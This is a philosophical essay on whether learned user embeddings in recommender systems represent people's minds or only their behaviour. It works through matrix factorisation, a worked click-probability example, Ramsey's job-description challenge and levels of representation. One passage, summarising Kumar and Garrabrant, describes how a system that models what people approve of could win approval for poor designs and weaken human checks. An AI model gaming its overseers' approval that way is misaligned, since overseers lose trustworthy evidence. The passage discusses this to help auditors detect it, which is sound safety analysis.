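# Philosophical Theories of Representation Applied to Learned User Embeddings

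## User vectors and the philosophical idea of representation

A user vector, or user embedding, is a list of numbers that a machine-learning system learns or computes to stand for one person. Video services, music apps, online shops and advertising networks use these vectors to predict what each user will click, watch or buy. A vector may have a few dozen entries or several hundred, and the numbers come almost entirely from records of what the person did.

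Engineers call these lists representations of users, and often add that they hold a person's interests, tastes or preferences. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word "representation" more strictly. Many inner states of animals, people and machines merely vary along with the things around them, and philosophers have worked out conditions for telling these from states that stand for something. Those conditions bear on the practical question of whether a user vector represents the person's mind, meaning what she likes and wants, or only her behaviour.

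### Factorising a table of ratings

The simplest way to get a user vector starts with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each film. Some cells hold ratings, but most are empty because each person has seen only a small share of the films. Matrix factorisation gives each person a short vector and each film a vector of the same length. To estimate a rating, the system takes the dot product of the person's vector and the film's vector, which means it multiplies their corresponding entries and adds up the results. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe vectors of roughly 20 to 100 entries.

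The system finds the numbers by comparing its estimates with known ratings and using the gradient of the error to adjust both sets of vectors. Koren and colleagues also describe a variant that makes clearer what a user vector is. With the film vectors held fixed, a person's vector is the list of numbers that reproduces her recorded ratings with the smallest squared error, subject to a penalty on large numbers. In this basic form, the system uses no information about her except her ratings.

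The vector leaves out even part of the information in the ratings. Some people rate everything harshly, and some films please nearly everyone, so the system usually keeps a separate correction for each user and each film. In Koren and colleagues' example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and a critical viewer, Joe, rates films 0.3 lower than average. The system's first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.9 stars, which it calculates without using Joe's vector.

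*Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that the designer chooses how many entries, or factors, each vector has but leaves their meaning open. People can sometimes name a factor afterwards. When Koren and colleagues plotted films from the Netflix data on the first two factors, one axis ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to mainstream formula. But these names depend on the choice of axes. Applying the same rotation to all the user and film vectors leaves every dot product, and therefore every prediction, unchanged, but each axis then stands for a mixture of the original factors.

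Where people leave no ratings, a system can use clicks instead. *Parallel Matrix Factorization for Binary Response* (2012) enters a 1 in the table where the user clicked an item and a 0 where she saw it and did not click, then predicts the probability of a click for each empty cell. A service may rank items by that probability, or by the probability multiplied by the value of a click to the service. The change from ratings to clicks matters for the question about minds because a rating is at least an explicit report of satisfaction. Koren and colleagues concede that, with clicks and viewing records, the exact level of a user's preference is hard to quantify, and a single event may have causes unrelated to preference. They treat repeated events as better evidence of opinion, which is sensible, but the designer is still inferring a mental state from behaviour on the system's behalf.

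### Ana, Ben and a video service

Suppose a video service represents each person and each clip with a vector of two numbers. Ana's vector is (2, 1) and Ben's is (1, 2). An outrage clip, made to provoke anger, has the vector (1, 0), and a documentary has the vector (0, 1). For any person and clip, the service computes the dot product of their vectors and passes it through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A dot product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and larger dot products give probabilities closer to 1.

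For Ana and the outrage clip, the dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and the logistic function of 2 is 0.88. For Ana and the documentary, the dot product is 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, which gives 0.73. Ben's values are reversed, with 0.73 for the outrage clip and 0.88 for the documentary.

| | Outrage clip (1, 0) | Documentary (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 1) | dot product 2, click probability 0.88 | dot product 1, click probability 0.73 |
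| Ben (1, 2) | dot product 1, click probability 0.73 | dot product 2, click probability 0.88 |

Each clip lies exactly on one axis, so it is natural to call Ana's first number her outrage number and her second her documentary number. The numbers in real vectors seldom have such clear labels.

A service that ranks by click probability shows Ana an outrage clip first. When the service later surveys her, she says she would rather be shown documentaries than outrage clips.

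Suppose the service's forecasts are excellent, and that over many showings Ana clicks the outrage clip 88% of the time and the documentary 73%. Her vector is then correct if it represents how likely she is to click, but it puts the two clips in the wrong order if it represents what she would rather be shown. Whether the service has got Ana wrong therefore depends on what the numbers in her vector are about. The survey alone does not settle that, since answering a survey is also behaviour and people sometimes shade their answers.

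If Ben too would rather see documentaries, his clicks match his wishes, so we can't tell from his case which of the two his vector represents. To find out, we need to look at users like Ana, whose clicks and wishes differ.

### Vectors computed from a history

A factorisation recommender stores Ana's vector as a row of numbers and updates it during retraining. Many newer systems store her history instead and compute the vector from it with a transformer, a neural network that processes sequences.

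*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Yandex, the Russian search company, runs for its advertising. Each user's history holds up to 8,192 past events, including searches, clicks on search results, and ads the user did or did not click. The network first learns from a year of such histories to predict whether a user clicked each ad and what she would engage with next. A large model then condenses the long history into one vector ahead of time, because doing so during an ad auction would take too long. A smaller model handles the most recent events when the request arrives. A final stage merges the two outputs into a user vector, and the predicted click probability is the logistic function of the dot product of that vector and the ad's vector, as in the Ana example. In live tests the system raised revenue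 from search advertising by 2.26%.

Several details complicate the idea that such a vector is a portrait of a person. The system refreshes the long-history part when the user clicks an ad and otherwise about once a week, so some of the vector may be several days out of date. It also takes in the page, the place on the page and the device, so Ana can get different vectors on her phone and her laptop within the same minute. *STARS* (2025) takes two vectors per person from one transformer. One comes from a special marker at the start of the sequence and serves as a "general-interest" embedding, while the other comes from the position of the last item and is used to predict the next one. It is not obvious which of the two would be *the* representation of Ana. An older difficulty, which Koren and colleagues mention in passing, is that several members of a household may share an account.

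The inputs are all behavioural. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) lists the logged attributes that a music recommender takes as input: the track, its artist and length, whether the request came from a smart speaker, whether the track came up in the organic feed, whether the listener pressed "like", and what fraction of the track she played. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines a user embedding as a function of the matrix that records the user's interactions. These inputs limit the evidence a system has, but they leave open what its states are about. The vector may be about more than behaviour, just as a person who learns about her friends' tastes only through what they say and do can still have thoughts about those tastes.

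A policy network chooses actions and learns from the rewards that follow. If one runs Ana's feed, at each step it combines what she just did (clicked, skipped, closed the app) with its hidden state, the internal numbers it carries over from earlier steps. It then assigns a probability to each clip it could show next. If the reward is minutes watched, training favours whatever internal processing led to choices that kept people watching.

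If Ana and Ben have reacted differently to the same clips, and such a network earns more reward by treating them differently from then on, some part of its hidden state must differ between them. That part functions as a user vector, although nobody designed a slot for each user. It is probably mixed with other information, such as the length of the session and which clips have already appeared. It also summarizes a record that the network helped to shape, since Ana can react only to the clips the network shows her.

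The description in Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* fits all of these systems, although its examples are language models. An upstream part turns an input into an intermediate vector, a downstream part turns that vector into an output, and some measure of goodness scores the output. In the video service, the upstream part is whatever produces Ana's vector (2, 1), and the downstream part is the dot product and the logistic function. In the policy network, the downstream part is everything between the hidden state and the choice of clip.

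### The thin and the thick sense of "representation"

Harding points out that machine learning has a thin sense of "representation" that covers any internal state of a neural network. In this sense, Ana's vector represents her as soon as the system computes it, and a vector of noise would too. Calling the vector a representation of her therefore makes no claim that could be tested.

Engineers do test whether user vectors are useful. In *Learning Representations of Social Media Users*, Benton (2018) holds that the quality of a user representation ultimately depends on the task, but he also names some less task-bound checks, such as whether it predicts a person's demographic features, socioeconomic class, mental health or future behaviour. These checks are reasonable, but a vector could pass the one for mental health because people in low spirits watch videos at three in the morning, even if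 no part of the system uses that connection.

Descriptions of user vectors often go beyond the thin sense of representation. Koren and colleagues describe each entry of a user vector as the user's degree of interest in films that score well on that factor. Kozaczuk and colleagues introduce user embeddings as vectors representing people's "historical actions and preferences", then set out to decompose them into behavioural modes such as dog lovers and binge-watchers. Interest and preference are states of mind. Someone who says that a number measures Ana's interest is saying what the number is about and implying what would make it wrong. This is a claim about representation in the thick sense that philosophers use. It may be true, but the arithmetic of the dot product does not establish it.

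The core of representation in the thick sense is aboutness. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano held that mental states are directed at objects, as a desire for chocolate is directed at chocolate. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) gives the example of an approaching cab. The cab is in the street and the state that lets a person step aside is inside her body, yet that state is somehow about the cab.

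Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. The ink on a shopping list is a vehicle, and its content is that the household needs milk. For Ana, the vehicle is the stored vector (2, 1), and the content is in dispute. Harding suggests that the natural vehicle in a neural network is the whole pattern of activations across inputs, which here means the vectors of Ana, Ben and every other user taken together. This has some merit, since a 2 counts as high only relative to other users' numbers.

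The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports that many philosophers regard a capacity for misrepresentation as essential to genuine representation. It gives the example of someone who glimpses a crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The inner state has the content *cat*, but its target, the thing it is aimed at on this occasion, is the paper, and this mismatch is the error. The target of a user vector is easy to name, since the service uses Ana's vector for Ana. Whether the vector misrepresents her depends on its content. It is correct if its content is "clicks outrage clips more often than documentaries", but mistaken if its content is "would rather be shown outrage clips".

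Martínez separates two questions that therefore remain open, whether this state is a representation at all (its status) and, if so, what it represents (its content). The state may not be a representation. Harding leaves room for the view that it is always misleading to say networks represent things, and that one can explain their behaviour entirely through the movement of points in a high-dimensional space or through the mapping from inputs to outputs. The multiplication alone explains why Ana's score is 0.88. The word "represents" is useful, if at all, for explaining why the multiplication keeps producing accurate scores for Ana.

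### Smoke, fire and correlation

Correlation alone is not enough for Ana's vector to represent something, because a representation must be able to keep its content when the world doesn't match it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes natural meaning, as when smoke means fire, from the meaning of sentences and thoughts. Measles spots naturally mean that Colleen has measles only if she has it. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning when she is well, and is then false, as a thought with the same content would be.

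Correlations in data are looser than the link between smoke and fire, but they still don't explain how a user vector could be wrong. Suppose that across a million users, the first number in the vector has a correlation of 0.9 with hours of outrage viewing. Ana's brother then borrows her account for a month and watches outrage clips every night, and her first number rises to 3. On a chart of the million users, Ana becomes a point some way off the line. The correlation describes how tightly the points cluster around that line. It doesn't establish that the number is supposed to be about Ana, which we would need in order to call the 3 a mistake.

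If the number represents whatever caused it, then it represents viewing by Ana or her brother, and her brother's viewing no longer makes it wrong. Martínez makes the same point with a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp. If both cause the same inner state, that state comes to mean "red, or white under a red lamp", and it can never be false. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A related problem is that correlation doesn't determine which link in a causal chain the vector represents. Ana's taste leads to a click, the click to a log entry, and the log entry to a change in her vector, and the vector correlates with all three. Correlation is also symmetric, so Ana's clicks correlate with her vector exactly as well as her vector correlates with her clicks, but nobody thinks that the clicks represent the vector.

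A natural repair is to appeal to normal conditions. Tree rings show a tree's age provided that no drought has stopped its growth, and the vector shows Ana's viewing provided that only Ana uses the account. But if the engineers decide what counts as normal, we learn only what the vector represents *to the engineers*. Martínez similarly warns that such conditions may yield only what a brain state represents for the scientists who study it. A user vector is better placed than a tree ring in one respect, because part of the system uses it, whatever it represents. The service multiplies Ana's vector by clip vectors and acts on the result, whereas nothing in the tree uses the rings.

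### Three families of theory

The main theories of representation differ in what they add to correlation, or put in its place.

According to informational theories, a state represents a condition because it carries information about it, meaning that the condition is more probable given the state than it would otherwise be. Smoke also carries information about fire, so defenders of these theories add a further ingredient, such as normal conditions or a function of indicating, to single out one condition as the content and make error possible.

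According to teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on the function that selection or training gave to the state or to the mechanisms that produce and use it. Misrepresentation is then roughly like the malfunction of a heart, and it occurs when a condition that the state's function requires does not hold.

According to structural theories, a set of states represents things as a map does, through relations among the states that correspond to relations among the things. An error is a mismatch between the two sets of relations, as when a map shows two towns in the wrong order along a road.

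The tests that follow come from these theories. Informational theories suggest measuring what Ana's vector carries about her, and whether that goes beyond her clicks. Teleosemantics suggests examining the training objective, and structural theories the distances between Ana's vector, Ben's and those of the clips. Some thinkers combine these approaches. The philosopher Egan quotes a definition by Nicholas Shea on which a system's function may come from evolution, from learning or, for organisms, from what helps them persist. Because it includes learning, the definition can cover a trained recommender. Harding, who wants criteria that people can apply to actual networks whichever theory they favour, asks that the vector carry information about a property, that the system use that information for its task, and that the vector be able in principle to misrepresent the property. Harding calls these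 building blocks and does not offer a strict definition. That seems right, because how much a vector must satisfy depends on which of three levels of representation a claim about minds requires.

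## How strict a sense of representation the question needs

The philosopher William Ramsey gives the most demanding answer. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he argues that researchers who study brains and neural networks often use "representation" for inner states that do some other job. Many user vectors come from neural networks, so his argument bears on them too. If he is right, Ana's vector may be a necessary part of the video service without being about her.

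### The job-description challenge

In his first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey asks anyone who describes an inner state as a representation to say what the state does, in physical or computational terms, that makes the description right. He calls this the job-description challenge. Scientists who posit a new kind of thing similarly tend to say what it does. A theory of genes, for example, lists the causal roles that genes play, and biochemists can then look for a structure that plays them.

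He compares this with a biologist who claims that an organ contains a pump. When colleagues ask how it pumps, she answers that it only absorbs a chemical. Her account of the organ may be accurate, but she has described a sponge, because a pump has to move material from one place to another.

A state therefore counts as a representation only if it has content and that content is relevant to what the state does in the system. If the content is "just along for the ride" (Sprevak 2011, *Review of Representation Reconsidered*), we have no reason to call the state a representation rather than a causal relay, a part that merely passes an effect along.

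Ramsey uses a compass to separate this challenge from the question of where content comes from. The needle's position depends on magnetic north, which explains why it indicates north rather than, for example, temperature. But someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that people use compasses to find their way. The compass serves as a representation because a hiker reads the needle to learn which way she is facing.

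The challenge is hard because there is no hiker inside a brain or a recommender. An account of representation that relies on an inner reader who understands the needle explains one mind by putting another inside it, but if it drops the reader and requires only something that countless ordinary objects do, it is no longer an account of representation. An engineer who looks at Ana's (2, 1) and reads it as "likes outrage" is in the hiker's position. Her reading gives the vector a meaning, much as drivers give meaning to a road sign, but the service computes Ana's scores without her.

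Allen Newell's definition of designation is too loose to settle the matter. Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed that X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey objects that his digestion takes a beer as input, and what it does next depends on what else he has eaten, but the beer doesn't designate his dinner. Similarly, Ana's scores depend on whether her brother borrowed her account and whether her phone died halfway through a clip, so under this definition her vector would designate both.

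Ramsey prefers to examine how a state works and then ask whether we would naturally recognise its job as representing. He thinks being able to describe a system in representational terms is not enough, since we can describe even a rock as acting on the belief that it needs to sit very still. He admits that his method relies on a judgement call. This is a weakness when we apply the method to user vectors, because few people have firm intuitions about lists of numbers in a video service.

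### Why detectors fail

Ramsey's main target is the receptor notion, which holds that an inner state represents a condition if that condition regularly and reliably causes it. Neuroscientists often call such a state a detector. In *The receptor notion and its problems*, Ramsey (2007) finds this notion in neuroscience, neural-network models and the study of animal minds. It is a common reason for saying that certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges and that certain cells in a frog's brain represent flies.

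On its own, the notion counts far too many things as representations. Lightning reliably causes thunder, but thunder doesn't represent lightning. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* mentions another of Ramsey's examples, rusting iron, which the notion would count as representing the presence of water and oxygen.

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to repair the notion by requiring that the state have a function. On his account, the state must depend on the condition and must have become part of the system's processing *because* of that dependence. This rules out thunder and rust, which no person or process put to use. The account also seems to fit a trained network well, because training tends to keep the inner states that respond to the right things.

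Ramsey answers with the example of a gun's firing pin. As Sprevak reports the argument, the pin responds reliably to the trigger and sets off the round, and the gunmaker put it there for that reason. It therefore meets both of Dretske's conditions, but nobody would say that it represents the trigger. A spark plug likewise stands between the accelerator pedal and the drive shaft without representing the pedal. In both cases the reliable causal link explains everything we want to explain, so attributing content adds nothing. Ramsey concludes that the same is true of detector cells in the brain, and that researchers could describe them as relay circuits without losing any explanation.

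Akagi agrees that it would be absurd to say the firing pin represents anything, but thinks Ramsey gave up the wrong premise. Sprevak objects that a detector may fail the challenge when we consider it alone but pass when we consider how the rest of the system uses it. An edge-detecting cell is part of a wider model of what is in front of the animal, and the animal acts successfully partly because the cell's activity is a good substitute for an edge in the world. The firing pin has one cause and one effect and is not part of any such model, which may be why it is such an effective example.

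### Notions that pass

Ramsey accepts two kinds of inner representation, and he finds both in classical computational theories, which explain thinking as the step-by-step manipulation of symbols.

He calls one of them the input-output representation. A calculator that multiplies by repeated addition, for example, contains a part that adds. We can describe that part as adding only if its inputs and outputs stand for numbers. In general, when we explain a large task by breaking it into smaller ones, the smaller tasks need inputs and outputs that represent something.

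The other kind, which Ramsey calls an S-representation, is an element of an internal model. A system can solve a problem about the world by working on a model of it, and the parts of the model then stand in for parts of the world. To show how this differs from a detector, Ramsey describes cars that have to get round an S-shaped bend. One car has a rod that turns the steering wheel the opposite way when it is pushed inwards. Another has a rudder that moves along a groove, and the front wheels follow the rudder's direction. The rod reacts to whatever pushes it, whereas the groove keeps the car on the road because it has the same shape as the bend.

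Ramsey believes that newer theories of the brain and of neural networks seldom contain anything like the groove. Sprevak disagrees, because neuroscientists also explain an animal's success by what it infers from an internal model. Philosophers still dispute whether a shared structure meets the challenge, but the contrast between rod and groove is useful for Ana whichever side is right.

### Ana's vector as a relay

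With two clips, it is easy to argue that Ana's vector is a relay. The outrage clip has the vector (1, 0), so her score for it depends only on her first number, which is the natural logarithm of her odds of clicking it, ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Her second number is the natural logarithm of her odds of clicking the documentary, ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The vector is therefore her click record in different units. Her past clicks set the two numbers, the numbers set the forecast of her future clicks, and training put them there because they link the two. The vector thus meets Dretske's conditions in the same way as the firing pin does.

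Now suppose the service adds a third clip, a rant against documentary makers, and learns its vector, (1, −1), from other people's clicks. Ana has never seen the clip. Her dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, which gives a click probability of 0.73. Ben's is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, which gives 0.27. If these forecasts prove accurate, the user vectors have done something that a relay between old and new clicks on the same clip could not do.

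The service can repeat the calculation for ten thousand clips and pick one, without showing Ana any of the others. Her two-number vector stands in for her during the calculation, and the service succeeds to the extent that the results match how she would respond. This looks more like the groove than the rod, and Sprevak thinks this kind of explanatory role can justify calling a detector a representation.

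Ramsey answers this too. He considers the view that a network's overall make-up represents its "know-how", and objects that this confuses a representation with a disposition. A spring's stiffness makes it stretch by the right amount even for a weight that nobody has ever hung on it, but the stiffness doesn't represent the weights. Perhaps Ana's vector is likewise only a disposition of the service to show certain clips. The comparison fails in one respect, because stiffness is a fact about the spring, and the spring can't be wrong about anything. The success of Ana's vector depends on a match with somebody outside the service, and when the match fails, the service shows her clips that she ignores.

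There is therefore a reasonable case that Ana's vector is an element of a model, but a weaker one that it is an input-output representation whose content is her interests. Koren and colleagues' description suggests a calculation with the right steps: find how much Ana cares about each factor, multiply by how much of that factor the film has, and add the results. But no part of training carries out the first step. Training adjusts all the numbers together to reduce the system's errors, and rotating the axes changes the supposed interests without changing any forecast. We can safely say that one step condenses Ana's record into the vector and another uses the vector to score a clip. This gives the vector a function, but so far that function involves nothing beyond what she is likely to click.

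### Replies to the challenge

Klein and Clutton, in *What Is the Job of the Job Description Challenge?*, argue that much of the recent literature answers a version of the challenge that isn't worth answering. They separate *esoteric* semantics, which concerns the relation between a representation and the world, from *exoteric* semantics, which concerns the meaning of representations within a computational framework. They identify three ways to look to cognitive science for an answer, two of which make the challenge trivial. On the third, which they defend, the answer depends on how the two kinds of semantics interact. It will therefore vary from case to case, and in some cases the challenge can be met.

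Their distinction is useful in Ana's case. The vector easily counts as a representation if we look only at its relation to the world, because her clicks shaped it. It also easily counts if we look only at the computation, because the service treats it as a point to compare with clips. The informative question is whether the computation works *because* the vector stands in that relation to Ana. The answer could differ between recommenders, and even between numbers in the same vector.

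A more radical reply is that talk of content belongs only to our explanation of the system. On Egan's deflationary view, a computational theory states which mathematical function a system computes. Statements about what its inner states represent are a gloss that connects the mathematics with the ability we wanted to explain. For Ana, the theory is the dot product and the logistic function, and "her interest in outrage" is a gloss that helps a product manager see why the forecasts are good. On this view, we don't need to find a further fact that makes the gloss true. We can still criticise the gloss, because a manager who reads "interest" will expect Ana to be happy with her feed, and the survey indicates that she isn't.

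The philosopher Rosa Cao takes the pragmatist view that the value of representation talk depends on what it helps us explain. Ward (2026) applies a similar test to *directive* states, which steer behaviour instead of describing the world. He argues that directive content helps explain behaviour when the state can bring about the same outcome through different sorts of behaviour. A rule that answers each outrage click with another outrage clip would fail this test. A policy network might pass if part of its hidden state kept Ana watching by different means, with outrage clips at night and short documentaries at breakfast. We would then have a reason to describe what the state aims at, but the aim would be the network's, and we would not yet have learned anything about Ana's wishes.

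These replies weaken the standard for representation in different ways, but they all leave something to find out. Even on Egan's view, a gloss that predicts Ana's complaints is better than one that doesn't.

### What researchers mean by the word

Neuroscientists' use of the word "representation" may not settle how strict the standard should be. Middlebrooks (2025), in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, brought neuroscientists and philosophers together to discuss the term, and one of them, Luis Favela, wondered whether neuroscientists themselves know what they mean by it.

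*Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023) describes a survey of 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers. They read short accounts of experiments, such as one in which a brain area responds to pictures of faces. They rated on a seven-point scale whether they would say that the brain activity *represents* the faces, is *about* them, *identifies* them, *carries information* about them, *responds* to them or *processes* them.

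Four studies varied the story. The first varied whether the activity came from a single neuron or a whole area, and the second varied whether the area responded only to faces or also to houses. The third added evidence that a wider network uses the area's response. In the fourth, an area that responds to faces also responded once to a house, so participants could call the response a mistake.

The disciplines differed little in how they applied the terms. The respondents were uncertain about which kinds of brain activity involve representations, and they preferred causal descriptions, such as "responds to", that don't imply representation. The survey was about brains, so its results apply only loosely to people who build recommenders. But they weaken any argument that Ana's vector is a representation because experts would call it one, since specialists hesitate even over a face-selective brain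 area, and Ana's vector is a harder case.

### Three levels

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort existing ideas of representation into three levels rather than settling on one meaning. Their group includes philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Cao among them. At Level 1, a representation is any inner state that carries information about something. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. At Level 3, the system must use the information, so that the state affects what happens downstream.

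Suppose the service's vectors have a third number, and Ana's vector is (2, 1, 4). The third number rises when someone watches at three in the morning, and it correlates with low mood across users. Every clip has a 0 in third place, so Ana's dot product with the outrage clip is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 4 × 0 = 2, and her click probability is still 0.88.

At Level 1, the third number represents late-night viewing and low mood. It also meets Level 2 if we have in mind a task such as screening for depression, since anyone could read it off the vector. It fails Level 3 because it doesn't affect any score. Plain matrix factorisation would probably not keep such a number, since the penalty on large numbers would shrink it towards zero. A network whose vectors serve several products could well keep it.

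Level 1 lets an engineer compare how much information different vectors contain without first settling what "representation" means, but it provides no way to identify errors. In Baker and colleagues' example, a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side. Her visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so we can't tell from information alone that they misrepresent it. Level 1 also leaves the content open. A cell that responds to edges could represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture, and at this level it represents all of them. Likewise, Ana's vector represents both her mind and her behaviour as long as it correlates with each, which makes "both" an uninformative answer to the question of which one it represents.

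Researchers typically work at Level 2 when they train a linear probe, a decoder that reads a property off inner states by taking a weighted sum. This level allows for error. If a brain area responds in the same way to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces, then at Level 1 it represents "face or face-like socket" and is never wrong. Once we assume that its task is to find other people, we can say that it misrepresents the socket. But what counts as an error depends on the task we assume, and the task of Ana's vector could be to predict her clicks or to find what she would rather be shown.

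Whether a format is usable also depends on the system using it. Baker and colleagues compare information in the retina to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only to someone who has the key and the means to decrypt it. So even if a probe can detect low mood in Ana's vector, the service may not extract that information.

Level 3 closes this gap but excludes whatever the system isn't currently using. It would exclude Ana's late-night number until somebody added a clip with the vector (0, 0, 1). Her score for that clip would be the logistic function of 4, or 0.98. A downstream effect also doesn't show what a state is about. If "use" meant only having an effect, the firing pin would count as a representation. To meet Ramsey's challenge, a state therefore needs more than a causal role. The match between the state and the thing it represents must explain why the system succeeds.

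Baker and colleagues don't regard the later levels as more correct than the earlier ones, since each supports a different kind of research. The same holds outside research, where people have quite different reasons for asking whether a user vector is a representation.

### What the verdict is for

An engineer who has to explain errors needs a state that the service uses and that can be wrong about the user, which means Level 3 together with a definite content. For example, after Ana's brother has used her account for a month, the first number in her vector is 3, and the service forecasts that she will click the outrage clip 95% of the time. When she comes back, she clicks it 88% of the time. The engineer can explain the error by saying that the vector overstates Ana's tendency to click, and can repair it by removing the brother's viewing from the record.

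Ana's complaint that she would rather see documentaries needs a different fix. The click forecasts are accurate, so cleaning up the record would not help. The engineer would have to change what the service ranks by, or train it on something other than clicks. An engineer who believes the vector already represents what Ana would rather be shown will look for the fault in the wrong place.

An auditor may have the opposite worry, that a system contains a model of people when it shouldn't. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) argues that AI safety researchers should give more attention to approaches that avoid modelling humans, partly because human models can make a system's output harder to check. Suppose a powerful system designs a city's transit network and people judge the design by looking at it. If the system works by modelling what people approve of, they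 will probably approve of its design whether or not it is good, so their approval is weaker evidence of the design's quality.

For this auditor, Ramsey's standard would be dangerously strict. A system could predict people's approval perfectly through states that Ramsey would call relays, and the auditor would pass it as free of human models while the problem remained. Level 3 may also be too strict, because later training could lead the system to use information it doesn't use now. Level 1 is too loose, since any transit planner whose input includes passenger numbers carries some information about people. It is sensible to start at Level 2, testing what a simple probe can read about people's reactions, and to use Level 3 only to decide how urgent a finding is. The auditor doesn't need proof that a state represents beliefs or wishes, because a forecast of which button people will press is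 enough to undermine the check.

A lawyer has less choice, because the law sets the standard. Article 4(4) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, in particular to analyse or predict their performance at work, economic situation, health, personal preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. The list includes both preferences and behaviour, so the lawyer needn't decide which of them Ana's vector represents. Forecasting her clicks counts as profiling because it predicts her behaviour.

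The definition also concerns what someone does with data, not whether a system's inner states are representations, so a company couldn't escape it by proving that its user vectors were only relays. The late-night number is a harder case because, if nobody uses it to evaluate Ana, its presence in the vector isn't obviously an evaluation of her health. It may still be personal data if the company can link it to her.

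The three would therefore sort the systems described so far in different ways:

| | Engineer explaining errors | Auditor looking for human models | Lawyer applying Article 4(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's stored vector (2, 1) | Counts, as a forecast of her clicks | Counts | Profiling |
| A late-night number that no clip uses | Doesn't count | Counts | Profiling if someone uses it to evaluate her |
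| The long-history part of Yandex's advertising vector | Counts, and may be wrong because it is out of date | Counts | Profiling |
| The two vectors from one transformer in *STARS* | Counts whichever one produced the faulty forecast | Counts both | Profiling |
| A policy network's hidden state | Counts the part that changes which clip comes next | Counts whatever a simple probe can read about the viewer | Profiling if the system uses it to predict an identifiable person's behaviour |

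The engineer, the auditor and the lawyer differ most over the policy network. The engineer can't tell by inspection which part of the hidden state matters, and would have to alter it and see how the network's choices change. The auditor can raise an alarm before anyone has run that test. The lawyer can reach a conclusion from the system's purpose and data, without examining the network.

Of the three, the engineer most needs to separate Ana's wishes from her clicks, because the right repair depends on the difference. The question of whether the state represents Ana's mind or her behaviour therefore calls for the engineer's standard. Under that standard, the service must use the state, its success must depend on the state matching Ana, and there must be a definite way for the match to fail. The standard does not settle which matches would be with Ana's mind.

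## What would count as representing a mind and not only behaviour

A system can match Ana's mind, as opposed to her behaviour, only where one can vary without the other. The main candidates are her preferences, beliefs, moods and lasting traits, each of which differs in its own way from a tendency to act.

A preference is a ranking, and Ana can prefer documentaries to outrage clips without acting on that preference. Some of her clicks may also not come from a preference, because a clip is at the top of the screen or she taps it out of habit.

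A belief represents the world as being a certain way, so it can be false. It also has no typical behaviour, because what people do depends on what they want as well as what they believe. Ana and her cousin both believe that a clip is a documentary, but Ana wants to watch one and presses play, while her cousin doesn't and scrolls past.

A mood is temporary and affects many kinds of behaviour at once. When Ana is in low spirits, she may skip comedies, leave messages unanswered and watch videos at three in the morning. The late-night number in her vector would then track her mood, but it would rise just as much for a cheerful nurse who works night shifts.

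A lasting trait, such as patience, is closest to a tendency to act, and arguably it is just a very broad one. But patience should also show in queues and in traffic, over many years, and the video service has data on Ana from only one setting. A number that rises when she sits through slow clips might represent her patience or only her tendency to sit through slow clips.

### Three views of preference

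Preference is the state that engineers most often claim to have captured, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

On a dispositional view, to prefer something is to be disposed to choose it. Economists who infer preferences from purchases use a similar idea. Ana's vector fits this view fairly well, because a disposition is more than a record of past acts (a glass can be fragile without ever breaking) and the vector can be used to predict her response to clips she has never seen. But Ana has more than one relevant disposition. She tends to click outrage clips when they appear in her feed, and if the service let her choose between feeds, she might well pick the one without them. The vector captures only her tendency to click, so saying that it represents her preference in this sense adds nothing to saying that it represents that tendency.

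On a functional view, a preference is an inner state that produces choices only in combination with beliefs. Someone who wants a documentary clicks what she believes to be one, so the same want leads to different clicks when her beliefs change. To represent a preference in this sense, a system has to represent what Ana wants separately from what she believes a clip to be. The vector (2, 1) doesn't do this. The service computes a probability directly from Ana's numbers and the clip's numbers, so any false belief behind a past click is already mixed into her vector.

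On Daniel Dennett's interpretive view, people have the beliefs and desires that an interpreter would attribute to them to predict what they do. Sober's *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* connects this view with Dennett's account of patterns. A series of data has a pattern if some rule can generate it in fewer symbols than it takes to list the series. Dennett considers such patterns real, so his view doesn't make preferences a fiction.

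If he is right, Ana's vector needn't match any particular item in her head. It compresses ten thousand click probabilities into two numbers, so it has captured a pattern. But an interpreter would consider everything Ana does, including her survey answers, the clips she closes after a few seconds and the documentary festival she pays to attend. The shortest description of all this behaviour may be that she wants documentaries and is easily provoked. Training on clicks alone does not favour a vector that separates what she wants from what provokes her.

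The functional view is the most useful for an engineer because it gives her something to vary. She can look for cases in which Ana's beliefs change while Ana's wants stay the same.

### The logical problem

Researchers who study animals have argued for decades about a similar distinction between mindreading, which is predicting others by attributing mental states to them, and behaviour-reading, which is predicting others from patterns in what they do.

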